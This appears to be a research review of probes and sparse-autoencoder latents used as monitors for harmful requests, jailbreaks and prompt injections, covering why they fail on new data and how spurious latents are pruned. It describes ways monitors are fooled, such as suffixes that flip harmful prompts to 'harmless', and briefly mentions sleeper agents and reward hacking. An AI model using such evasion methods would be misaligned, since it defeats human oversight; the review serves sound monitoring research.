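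The prompts in the last two columns mean the same thing, so the probes must be responding to the wording. This is evidence that they rely on an artefact, though it isn't clear which feature of the wording matters. GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that resembled the original words, and one example in those instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes", so some of the harmless versions may have been odd sentences. GPT-4o's rewording may also have brought the prompts closer to the style of Alpaca, which a language model wrote.

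Individual words also affect the probes. XSTest is a set of prompts designed to identify overcautious models, and its safe prompts contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts.

These controls don't fully explain the drops in performance on new datasets. They mostly show probes flagging harmless prompts, whereas the largest drops came from missed harmful ones. A probe that relies on one dataset's phrasing could easily make both kinds of mistake. One could test this by rewording harmful prompts from the training source and checking whether the probe starts to miss them.

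When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of each harmful set and 99.8% of each harmless set. The models can therefore distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, at least when asked, but the probes did not make good use of that ability.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on just one harmless and one harmful source, so a probe could easily learn to tell the sources apart. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested whether a more varied training set fixes this. He combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total, about half of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, which try to get a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in emails or other material that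 an AI agent reads.

Ordinary cross-validation splits all the prompts at random, so the training and test sets contain prompts from the same datasets. Fomin compared this with training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out, repeated for each dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, and across four models it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Some of the drop may come from combining the scores of many separately trained probes into a single AUC, because the probes may score on different scales.

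The variety did help. On AdvBench, Fomin's probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 91% of the requests without having trained on any of them, while Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15% and 42%. But Fomin's training data still included HarmBench, a similar dataset. When he left both out, average accuracy on the two fell from 71% to 45%. A new dataset is therefore a much easier test if the training data include a similar one.

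Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe could predict their labels from any feature that identifies the dataset. A linear classifier could identify a prompt's source from its activations 89% of the time. Even on five datasets that mix the two classes more evenly, accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the probe hadn't trained on the dataset.

Fomin also compared the probe's weight vector with the 16 directions that best identify a prompt's dataset. These directions accounted for 9.2% of the vector's norm, against 0.4% for random directions. Some overlap would be expected even for a perfect probe, because if many datasets contain only one class, directions that separate datasets will also tend to separate malicious prompts from benign ones.

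To look at individual latents, Fomin trained a latent probe on all the datasets, then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. If wⱼ is latent j's weight in the full probe and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset i, its retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

A retention near 1 means that the weight never shrinks much, whichever dataset is left out. A negative value means that the weight changes sign at least once. Among the 50 latents with the largest weights, Fomin classified those with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, which gave 14 (28%) for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff, ranging from 14% to 56% for cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7.

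Comparing firing rates on the combined data isn't enough to find shortcuts. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts fire at least one and a half times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, as a good latent would, but one of these six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

But a latent that depends on one dataset isn't necessarily spurious. Six of Llama's shortcuts trace back to Mosscap, a collection of attempts to make a model reveal a password. Mosscap is almost the only source of such attempts in the training data, so even a latent that correctly detects them could lose its weight when Mosscap is missing. However, Fomin put the same instructions about protecting a password in front of every Mosscap prompt. A latent that responds to those instructions would also fire when an innocent user talks to the same system, and retention can't distinguish it from a latent that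 detects the attempts themselves.

In the most important check, removing the 14 latents changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, which Fomin attributes to other features taking over. He therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. His results show that performance falls on new datasets and that many influential latents depend on particular datasets, but they don't prove that the two are connected.

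### Different training prompts, different activations

If probes learn artefacts because the artefacts predict the label, training on prompts where they don't predict it should help. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports an experiment of this kind from October 2026, in which probes were trained on XSTest. Harmful prompts in XSTest use the same alarming words as the safe ones. For example, a safe prompt about killing a Python process has a harmful counterpart about killing a person. For the scores on XSTest itself, each probe was trained on seven of eight groups of prompts and tested on the eighth.

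On XSTest, the probes for four models reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. Probes trained on all of XSTest were then tested on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. Their AUCs there were 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier, so the weakest probe had little advantage left.

The fall in AUC could have several causes, but the false alarms described earlier, on OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are labelled harmless, suggest that the probes may be responding partly to wording. At the same threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. However, OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation, so some of the prompts counted as false alarms may be mislabelled.

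The threshold transferred even worse than the ranking. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

Probes for other kinds of misbehaviour sometimes transfer better. The same paper describes probes that Bergen and colleagues trained on synthetic examples to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. These probes also worked in test environments that they hadn't been trained on. MacDiarmid and colleagues had earlier studied "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. Directions found in one sleeper agent worked in others with different hidden goals, provided that the agents shared a base model. Reliance on artefacts therefore isn't inevitable, although a probe can also transfer because both datasets share an artefact.

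In *Prompted to Discriminate*, also from October 2026, David and Fomin kept the same training prompts but changed which activations the probe used. They added a short instruction after each prompt asking the model to classify it, and the probe used the activations at the end of that instruction. They held out one dataset at a time, as Fomin had, but used 13 benchmarks and three models. For Llama-3.1-8B, asking whether the input was malicious or benign raised the average AUC by 3.8 points. Asking the model to choose between two meaningless classes, A and B, raised it by 3.6 points, while adding an unrelated fact about the ocean instead made almost no difference.

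The A and B version contains no words about attacks, so adding such words to the prompt can't explain the improvement. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. The probes also remained fragile, as an instruction just to read the message carefully lowered Llama's AUC on Mosscap from 83 to 63 points with the same prompts and labels.

Their results for Gemma-4-12B suggest that artefacts may not be the whole problem. Without an added instruction, the direction that separated malicious from benign prompts varied between sources, and a probe reached an AUC of only 0.74 on sources left out of its training. With the instruction, the directions aligned much better and the AUC rose to 0.93. The model may represent maliciousness differently in different kinds of text, in which case even a probe that had found the right feature in training could fail elsewhere. But the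 directions would also vary if each partly reflected artefacts of its own source.

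## Relevant latents that fail on shifted data

The other possible cause of a probe's failure on new data is non-transferring latents, which track the right concept in the training texts but not elsewhere. The more of a probe's errors they cause, the less accuracy pruning can recover.

### The "living room" latent

The clearest example is the "living room" latent, number 122774 in the autoencoder that Kantamneni and colleagues used on Gemma-2-9B. It identifies English sentences containing that phrase with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC drops to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences.

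Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the latent responds to the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. They had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and measured the latent's activation on each translation. The latent was most active on the English phrase and didn't fire at all on the French one. This evidence is unusually direct because the test uses only the phrase, not a dataset whose other properties could affect the result.

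An AUC of 0.64 is somewhat better than chance. If a latent fires on a fraction p of the positive examples and on none of the negative ones, its AUC is p + (1 − p)/2, because ties count as half. An AUC of 0.64 would mean that the latent fires on 28% of the French positives, compared with 98% of the English ones. In those French examples, it may be responding to other words about houses, or to words that the translation left in English.

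The other latents in the probe didn't make up for the loss. A latent for indoor settings fell from 0.87 to 0.62, one for parts of a house such as basements and kitchens fell from 0.75 to 0.62, and one for rooms and enclosed spaces fell from 0.69 to 0.47. None of the eight latents with the largest mean differences scored above 0.65 on the French sentences. A probe can do better than its best latent by combining several, but these were all weak, and pruning raised the probe's AUC by only 0.024.

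Someone judging latents by their descriptions would keep latent 122774, because its description, "Mentions of living rooms", is correct but doesn't specify which languages the mentions are in.

### Eight shifted datasets

One latent could be a fluke, so it helps to compare whole probes. Kantamneni and colleagues did this on eight shifted datasets with 300 test examples each:

- Three came from tasks that involve finding a phrase, such as "living room" or "social security", with the language of the text changed.
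- Three came from tasks about historical figures, such as whether a person was a politician. The researchers altered the way the names were written or replaced the figures with cartoon characters.
- Two came from GLUE-X, an existing collection with harder versions of standard language tests. One tests grammaticality and the other logical entailment.

They trained the probes on the original data as usual. They didn't select the best of several probes, because validation examples from the original data are a poor guide to performance on the shifted data. A single latent probe often did worse than a dense logistic regression.

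Both probes start from the same activations. If the dense probe still works after the shift, the activations still carry the information in roughly the form it had in training, and the latent probe fails to recover it. Artefacts in the training data are a less natural explanation, since the dense probe could have learned them too. But latent probes also did slightly worse without any shift, so the shift doesn't explain the whole difference.

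The test sets are also small. If half of the 300 examples are positive, an AUC near 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.03, so noise could easily explain a difference of a few points on one dataset, but not the fall from 0.99 to 0.64.

### Harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a larger test on a single task, detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. They expected latent probes to do better than dense ones on shifted data because a probe limited to a few latents is less able to fit minor artefacts. They also reasoned that if the latents match the model's concepts, the most useful ones should stay useful when the data shifts.

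The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They also turned some harmful prompts into harmless ones, for instance by asking only how many words the text contains. The 3,850 shifted examples came from other datasets, including AdvBench, and used jailbreaks and harmless transformations that didn't appear in training. One new transformation was a request to repeat the prompt in capital letters.

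The dense probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the shifted data. Probes on a single latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents could, and they were nearly perfect on new examples from the training sources, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted set.

The dense probe succeeded here, although the dense probes that Wang and colleagues trained on similar sources missed most of the requests in AdvBench. The difference may be due to Smith and colleagues' more varied training set and their use of AUC, which doesn't depend on where the threshold is placed. While inspecting latents, Smith and colleagues also noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. This cleaning helped both kinds of probe, so such artefacts are unlikely to explain why the latent probes did worse, although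 others may have remained.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x. This lowered the AUC by 0.0018 on held-out data from the training sources, but by 0.048 on the shifted data. The drop can't come from choosing too few latents, because these probes could use the whole reconstruction. The reconstruction error ε apparently contains information that is nearly redundant on data from the training sources but matters on shifted data.

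The pruning method therefore matters. Retraining a probe on the remaining latents discards ε, along with any spurious traces in it, and that may hurt performance on shifted data more than the pruning helps.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations for the gap. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and it depends partly on the values of whoever labelled the prompts. The autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely, or have no latents for some of them. Spurious signals may also have latents as clean as those for the true signal, in which case limiting the number of latents doesn't steer the probe toward the right ones. Pruning could fix this last problem, but the researchers had already done much the same thing by cleaning the data.

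Marks, who had worked on the biographies experiment, objected that tests like this are weak evidence about autoencoders. Even if the latents matched human concepts perfectly, he argued, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalise much better than a dense probe. He thinks a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones to keep or delete. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that he would have been content if latent probes had performed only slightly worse than dense ones, but that a large gap suggests the latents aren't the right concepts.

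Marks is right that a sparse probe can pick the wrong latents from a perfect dictionary. But this doesn't explain the result for the reconstruction, which involves no selection of latents. A person choosing latents by hand would choose from the same incomplete set.

### Answerability

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether a question can be answered, a more abstract concept than harmful intent or a phrase like "living room". They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a standard dataset of passages with questions about them, to search for latents in Gemma 2 that separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Most of their probes had a single latent as input.

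Four other datasets tested whether the latents generalised:

- IDK has 484 questions in the style of SQuAD.
- BoolQ has 2,000 yes-or-no questions about passages.
- A synthetic set has 2,000 equations, some of which contain a variable with no given value.
- Another synthetic set has 600 questions about a person's age, where the person is either a well-known actor or a made-up name.

On SQuAD, the best latents reached about 0.8 accuracy and the dense probe about 0.9. On the other datasets, neither kind of probe was reliably better. Several latents and the dense probe did well on the equations, and a few latents matched the dense probe on IDK. The latents did badly on BoolQ, but some did fairly well on the questions about actors, where the dense probe did badly. Dense probes trained on different samples from SQuAD also varied a lot in how well they did on the new datasets, so small differences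 in the training data can matter as much as the choice between latents and raw activations.

Heindrich and colleagues then searched each dataset separately and found that each had a latent with accuracy above 80%. But the latents that worked well for BoolQ, the equations and the actors were not the ones the SQuAD search had found. They conclude that useful latents exist but that the standard way of selecting them fails.

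A latent for famous people could also do very well on the set about actors without representing answerability, because the questions in that set differ only in the name. Showing that the autoencoder has a general latent for answerability would require a single latent that works on all five datasets.

In either case, pruning wouldn't solve the problem, because it can't add a latent that the selection missed. Adding more latents from the search on SQuAD didn't help either. Groups of up to five beat the best single latent on SQuAD, but not on the other datasets.

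### A result in favour of latents

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) report a case where latents transferred better than raw activations. They trained probes on synthetic prompts to detect harmful requests related to biological weapons. One test set contained similar prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted to base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. On this set, the probe on latents had an AUC of 0.96 and the probe on raw activations had an AUC of 0.90, a larger difference than on the untranslated prompts.

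It isn't clear why translation did so little harm here when it nearly disabled the latent for living rooms. The probe could draw on many latents, and those for topics such as dangerous pathogens may be less tied to one language than a latent for a two-word phrase. In addition, 90% of the autoencoder's training data was biology. Bricken and colleagues describe their work as preliminary. In their test on a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations did slightly better on the one dataset that wasn't synthetic.

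The main objection concerns the comparison with raw activations. Bricken and colleagues combined the tokens of each prompt by max-pooling, taking the highest value that each probe input reached on any token. This makes sense for a latent, because the maximum shows whether its feature appears anywhere in the prompt. But taking the maximum of each entry in an activation vector separately produces a vector that may combine values from hundreds of tokens and resemble the activations on none of them. Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooling works poorly for raw activations.

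They tested a better alternative, in which the probe learns which tokens to read. If xₜ is the activation vector of token t, the score is

Σₜ aₜ(v · xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ).

The vector v plays the same role as the weights of an ordinary probe, and q determines how much attention each token gets. Training sets both. The attention weights aₜ sum to 1, so the score is a weighted average over the tokens.

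On a random sample of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, latent probes that read only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Max-pooling the latents raised the win rate to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the attention-based probe. The paper gives the sample size as 60 datasets, though the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Either way, the rates depend on a handful of datasets.

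These results weaken the case for latents, but they don't refute the result on translated prompts, because they come from data without a shift. An attention-based probe might also have had trouble with Korean or base64. To find out, someone would have to train one on the bioweapons data and test it on the translations. Bricken and colleagues suggested trying attention-based pooling for both latents and raw activations.

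Better pooling may also matter less for some tasks. Smith and colleagues found that max-pooling only slightly outperformed reading the marker that ends the user's turn, perhaps because the model has already gathered the relevant information there.

### New combinations of features

A latent might stop tracking its concept because the autoencoder's encoder estimates its activation incorrectly, a problem Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) examine in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. The encoder estimates all the latent activations in a single pass, and training adjusts it to features that often occur together. When familiar features occur in a new combination, its estimates can be wrong, even if each feature has a correct direction in the dictionary.

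For example, suppose the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three unit-length directions, d₁, d₂ and d₃, at 120° to each other, so d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0. In training, feature 2 occurs with either feature 1 or feature 3, but features 1 and 3 never occur together. Each feature that is present has a positive strength sᵢ, and the activation x is the sum of sᵢdᵢ over the features present.

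The encoder estimates the first latent as ReLU(e · x), where e is a learned vector. This estimate is exact when features 1 and 2 occur together only if e · d₁ = 1 and e · d₂ = 0. Since the three directions add up to zero, e · d₃ must then be −1. This causes no error in training, because when features 2 and 3 occur together, e · x is −s₃, which ReLU correctly turns into zero.

When features 1 and 3 occur together, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5, the encoder's estimate for the first latent is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If feature 3 were at least as strong as feature 1, the latent wouldn't fire at all. It would look like a latent that doesn't transfer, even though its direction is right and feature 1 is present.

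The alternative, called per-sample inference, solves a new problem for each input. It looks for the activations zᵢ that minimise

½‖x − Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λΣᵢ|zᵢ|,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A standard algorithm for this, FISTA, starts with every activation at zero. It adjusts them all to reduce the reconstruction error, moves each one toward zero by a fixed amount, and repeats these steps until the values settle. Nothing in this procedure depends on which features occurred together in training. In the example, with a small λ and no negative activations allowed, it recovers 0.8 and 0.5 almost exactly.

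In the abstract published in the conference proceedings, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute most of the failure to the encoder and say that per-sample inference helps considerably even with an autoencoder's own dictionary. They reach a different conclusion in the full text, in a version corrected after publication. They tested synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 features, in which the feature that determines the label appears only with some of the others in training and only with the rest in testing. With the true dictionary, per-sample inference using FISTA had an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations. With the autoencoder's dictionary, replacing the encoder with FISTA made no meaningful difference, because many of the learned directions were wrong.

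The full text deserves more weight than the abstract because it contains the experiments. The encoder can cause the failure in principle, but the dictionary was the larger problem in these tests. Faulty dictionary directions would also make pruning less precise, because subtracting zᵢdᵢ from the activations would remove something other than the intended feature.

A better dictionary did help when the problem was small. With up to 500 features, a slower method that alternates between FISTA and dictionary updates gave an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for a dense probe. With thousands of features, this method also failed to learn the right directions and was less accurate than the dense probe.

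It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. On eight text datasets with activations from Gemma-2-2B, the slower method averaged 95.8%, the autoencoder 94.6% and the dense probe 95.6%, but none of these tests involved a distribution shift. The living-room latent would be a good test case. Running FISTA on the French sentences with the existing dictionary would show whether the encoder misses a feature that is present or the latent's direction represents only the English phrase.

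### Changing how the autoencoder is trained

If the autoencoder learns which features tend to occur together, one remedy is to break up those patterns during training. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing a random 30% of the words or tokens in the training text with "...". The autoencoder then trains on the language model's activations for the altered text.

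In absorption, a specific latent replaces a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. For example, a latent for words starting with S may end up covering only short words. This saves the autoencoder from using two latents at once, but the latent then misses longer words that start with S. A probe that relies on it will fail wherever those words matter.

On the eight shifted datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, masking raised the average AUC by 1.48% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B. Dense probes still scored higher for both models. These results are for autoencoders with 4,096 latents, of which about 20 are active at a time.

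The gain doesn't necessarily mean the latents became more robust to shifts. With the same settings, masking also raised Pythia's accuracy on ordinary probing tasks by 2.1 points, so its latents may have become better in general. For Gemma, performance improved on the shifted datasets while accuracy on the ordinary tasks fell by 0.3 points, which fits better with a specific effect on robustness.

Autoencoders can also be trained on more relevant text. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on conversations, because the originals were trained on general text. This closed about half the gap between latent probes and the dense probe, but recovered much less of the information missing from the reconstruction. The loss in AUC on shifted data fell from 0.048 to 0.039. Retraining the autoencoders from scratch on conversations worked about as well as fine-tuning, and adding the probe's training prompts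 to the training data made no significant difference.

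## How spurious latents are identified and removed

Pruning works only if researchers can identify a probe's spurious latents and if deleting them removes the information they carry. Researchers have tried several methods for doing both, which differ mainly in how much prior knowledge of the artefact they require.

### Ranking latents by their effect on the probe

A dictionary can have more than 100,000 latents, so the first step is to find the few that matter to the probe. If a dense probe reads the same layer as the autoencoder, its score splits into a sum:

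w · x = constant + Σᵢ zᵢ(w · dᵢ) + w · ε.

Each latent contributes its activation zᵢ multiplied by w · dᵢ, which measures how well the latent's direction lines up with the probe's weights. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turn this into an attribution score:

Iᵢ = (w · dᵢ)(mean of zᵢ over positive examples − mean of zᵢ over negative examples).

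This is the latent's share of the average gap between the two classes' scores. A latent with the same average activation in both classes has a share of zero, however closely its direction aligns with the probe's.

Ranking latents only by their alignment w · dᵢ is simpler, but it is much worse at finding the ones that most affect the probe's score. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe trained on Gemma-2-9B activations to detect whether a statement is true. They compared the 16 latents with the largest alignment to 16 chosen using both alignment and activations. The two lists shared only three latents. Deleting the latents chosen by alignment alone changed the probe's score by 16% on average, compared with 40% for those chosen using both.

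The list also depends on the penalty used to fit the probe. Tiwari and colleagues fitted logistic regressions for the same task with penalties of different strengths, and all the regressions had a training accuracy of at least 98%. Of the 30 most important latents in the probe fitted without a penalty, about 23 stayed in the top 30 under the mildest penalty and only about 4 under the strongest. Probes with similar training accuracy can therefore need quite different deletions.

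For latents in earlier layers, the effect on the probe isn't a simple product, because the later layers process the activations before the probe reads them. Marks and colleagues define the effect of such a latent as

m(x with zᵢ set to 0) − m(x),

where m is −log of the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. Computing this exactly would take a separate run of the model for each latent. They approximate it by multiplying −zᵢ by the slope of m with respect to zᵢ, which a single backward pass provides for every latent at once. A more accurate version averages the slope over ten points between zero and the latent's actual activation. They then add up the effects over the tokens of each text, average over the texts and keep the latents above a threshold. In the biographies experiment, this left 67 latents for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B.

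### A person reads the latents

Marks and colleagues judged these latents by hand, looking at the texts from a large general collection that activate each one most strongly and at the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia latents and 43 of the 46 Gemma latents irrelevant to telling professors from nurses.

In principle, the person judging the latents needs to know only the intended task. They don't need gender labels, or even to suspect that gender is a problem. But the researchers built the biased dataset themselves, so they knew what to look for. Someone who didn't might miss a subtler artefact, or delete a hospital latent because it seemed to be about places instead of professions. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may describe the same latent differently.

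### A language model reads the descriptions

Kantamneni and colleagues replaced the person with two language models. For each of three tasks, they took the eight latents whose mean activations differed most between the classes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the latents by relevance to the task. The researchers then built probes on the top k latents in o1's ranking, for every k from one to eight.

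o1 was told what the shift would be and instructed to rank latents lower if that shift made them spurious, but it was not given the latents' scores on the shifted data. Even so, o1 had more information than most people who run a monitor would have, since they seldom know how future inputs will differ from the training data.

The table gives the ranking for the task of detecting "living room", where the shifted test consisted of French translations. The descriptions are shortened.

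| Rank by o1 | Latent | Description | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122774 | Living rooms or parlors | 1.000 | 0.640 |
| 2 | 98707 | Indoor settings, times of day | 0.870 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 100016 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.690 | 0.474 |
| 4 | 7498 | Parts of a house, such as the basement | 0.752 | 0.621 |
| 5 | 78823 | Places and attractions, especially in travel | 0.670 | 0.453 |
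| 6 | 116246 | Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.747 | 0.540 |
| 7 | 40168 | Technical terms from computing and engineering | 0.922 | 0.451 |
| 8 | 51330 | Materials and equipment for laboratory experiments | 0.732 | 0.648 |

The clearest success is latent 40168, which did no better than chance in French. It was the second-best latent in English, so selection on training data alone would have kept it. The clearest failure is latent 51330, which o1 ranked last but which had the highest AUC in French. Its lead over the living-room latent is well within the noise of a 300-example test, so the two are best treated as tied.

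Kantamneni and colleagues say that the ranking roughly follows the French AUCs. That is true of the first seven latents, where the rank correlation is 0.75 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Including the eighth lowers it to 0.17. Sorting the latents by their English AUC gives 0.21, so for this task o1 did no better than a method that ignores the descriptions. Eight latents are too few to show which method is better in general.

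The researchers did not investigate latent 51330 further. They suggest that its description may be poor, or that the test set has some spurious quality that the latent detects. The second explanation is plausible because a translation keeps many properties of the original, such as topic and approximate length. If the sentences without "living room" are more often about science, their French versions will be too. The latent would then help on this test despite having nothing to do with living rooms, and removing it because a judge correctly called it irrelevant would lower the probe's score.

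Karvonen and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, but gave it the evidence for each latent instead of a finished description. The prompt contained the five passages from 10,000 samples of web text that most strongly activated the latent, and the five words the latent promoted most. Claude rated from 0 to 4 how closely the latent related to each concept. It often gave related latents a 0, an error that leads to deleting useful latents, so the researchers treated any latent scoring 1 or more as related to the concept.

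The researchers compared Claude's ratings with their own on 60 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If both raters called half of the latents related, these values would mean 72% and 79% agreement. The researchers had used disagreements on labelled examples to improve the prompt, so agreement on new latents may be lower.

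### Why descriptions mislead

A judge can reason well and still prune the wrong latent if the latent's description is wrong. One latent identifies Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 but is described as names of researchers. Another identifies places in the United Kingdom with an AUC of 0.978 but is described only as professional roles, locations and organisations.

Latent 78823, fifth in the table, shows how much descriptions can vary. Claude described it as responding to places, attractions and experiences, particularly in travel. For a different experiment on the same autoencoder, GPT-4o described it as responding to events, activities or items in particular settings. It is the best single latent for recognising clickbait headlines, with an AUC of 0.967, but neither description hints at this, so a judge pruning a clickbait probe would probably delete it.

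Such errors arise partly because the descriptions are based on the texts in a general collection that activate a latent most strongly. The probe may instead depend on weaker activations, in kinds of text that are rare in that collection. Descriptions that are better on average wouldn't necessarily solve this. In Chanin's audit of autoencoder benchmarks, the automatic descriptions for one widely used autoencoder scored 0.84 out of 1 for predicting when latents fire, but that score is an average over randomly chosen latents, not the ones a particular probe uses.

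A more direct check is to look at where a latent activates in the probe's own training texts. Bricken and colleagues did this for their bioweapons classifiers and found a latent with a large weight towards "harmless" that fired on instructions for formatting academic papers, such as a request for 2,000 words with headers in italics. An accurate general description of the latent might not have revealed why it was useful to the classifier.

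### Labels for the unwanted attribute

If the artefact is already known, nobody has to interpret the latents. Karvonen and colleagues train a second probe to predict the unwanted attribute, such as gender, and compute each latent's attribution score for that probe. They then delete the N latents with the largest scores, positive or negative. This takes seconds once the activations are available. Claude rated most of the selected latents as interpretable.

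This method requires labels for the unwanted attribute on texts where it doesn't coincide with the intended label. In the biased set of biographies, the second probe would be a copy of the first. Anyone who has such texts can also use simpler methods, such as training on balanced data or erasing a linear direction for gender.

It is also unclear how many latents to delete. Karvonen and colleagues increased the number until they could see differences between autoencoders. They found that larger models required more deletions, and they call the best number an open problem.

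Chanin's tests on synthetic data suggest that the number of latents deleted matters a great deal. He compared how well pruning removed a bias with how closely each dictionary matched the true features. When he deleted ten latents, more accurate dictionaries tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.65. They tended to do worse with more deletions, with a correlation of −0.15 at 100 and −0.64 at 500. One possible reason is that an accurate dictionary has only a few latents for the unwanted attribute, so further deletions remove features that the probe needs.

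### Comparing several datasets

Another approach is to check whether a latent's association with the label holds in other datasets. Nobody has to guess the artefact beforehand, but the check requires several labelled datasets that don't all share it.

Bricken and colleagues counted how often their formatting latent fired in each of their test sets. In three synthetic sets, it fired on 10% to 15% of the prompts, most of them harmless. When they set the latent to zero and retrained the classifier, performance fell on those three sets but not on two other synthetic sets or on a set called "human". Someone who tested the pruned classifier only on the first three sets would have concluded that the latent was worth keeping.

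They then tested the artefact by taking 300 harmful prompts and adding each of three suffixes that activate the latent, which gave 900 prompts. The classifier on latents and the one on raw activations both switched their label from harmful to harmless for almost all of these. Suffixes chosen using the largest weights on raw activations, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", had little effect.

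This is strong evidence that the artefact affected both classifiers, although the suffixes may have changed more than the formatting. One suffix is a request for an answer written "as if speaking to a biology student", which may suggest a harmless purpose. The result also shows that latents can help people find an artefact in a dense probe, even if nobody plans to use a latent probe.

The comparison is useful only if the datasets differ enough. Heindrich and colleagues wrote five variations of their prompt template for SQuAD questions and found that neither the latents nor the dense probe was sensitive to them, but neither was reliable on datasets of a different kind. Even a clear difference between datasets can be ambiguous, as with the Mosscap-dependent latents in Fomin's probe.

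### Four ways to remove a latent

Let S be the set of latents that someone has decided to prune. There are four common ways to remove them:

1. In a latent probe, drop the columns for the latents in S and refit the logistic regression on the rest: p = σ(Σ wᵢzᵢ + b), where the sum leaves out S and both w and b are new.
2. In a dense probe, subtract the latents' contributions from the activation vector and leave the probe unchanged. The new input is x′ = x − Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over S.
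3. Make the same subtraction in an earlier layer, then let the later layers run on the result. If F stands for those layers, the probe reads F(x′) instead of F(x).
4. Use the second or third method, then retrain the probe on the altered activations.

Dropping the spurious latents' columns and refitting the probe is the cleanest option, because the refitted probe can use only the remaining latents. This also prevents it from using the reconstruction error ε, which was useful on shifted data in Google DeepMind's harmful-intent experiments.

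Subtracting the pruned latents' contributions from an activation preserves the reconstruction error ε, so the edited vector x′ equals the reconstruction without those latents, plus ε. The probe's score changes by −Σ zᵢ(w · dᵢ), where w is the probe's weight vector and the sum runs over the pruned latents, with activations zᵢ and decoder directions dᵢ. This makes the effect on each text easy to calculate, and the probe is otherwise unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues tested biased probes after setting the chosen latents to zero, without retraining the probes.

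Setting latents to zero can also shift every score in the same direction. Suppose the pruned latents add 2 to the average score. After subtraction, the average falls by 2, and many positive texts may end up below the old threshold even if the ranking has improved. Replacing each zᵢ with its average μᵢ avoids this shift on the training data:

x′ = x − Σ (zᵢ − μᵢ)dᵢ.

Marks and colleagues set latents to zero, but in the comparison where they removed individual neurons, they set the neurons to their average values. Moving the threshold or refitting only b would also correct the shift.

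Deleting latents in earlier layers can remove an attribute before the model uses it to compute others. For example, if latents for female pronouns feed a later latent for biographies of women, deleting the pronoun latents may also stop the later one from activating. Marks and colleagues deleted latents throughout Pythia, using separate autoencoders for its embeddings and several parts of each layer. But later layers may also need the deleted latents to represent the target concept. In Gemma, the deletions impaired the classifier until the researchers retrained it.

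This method also takes more computation, because changing an earlier layer means running all the later layers again. Using the altered run for the model's answers as well would avoid the extra computation but could change the answers. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted 16 latents that mattered to both their probe and the model, 12% of the model's true-or-false answers changed, compared with less than 1% for random latents.

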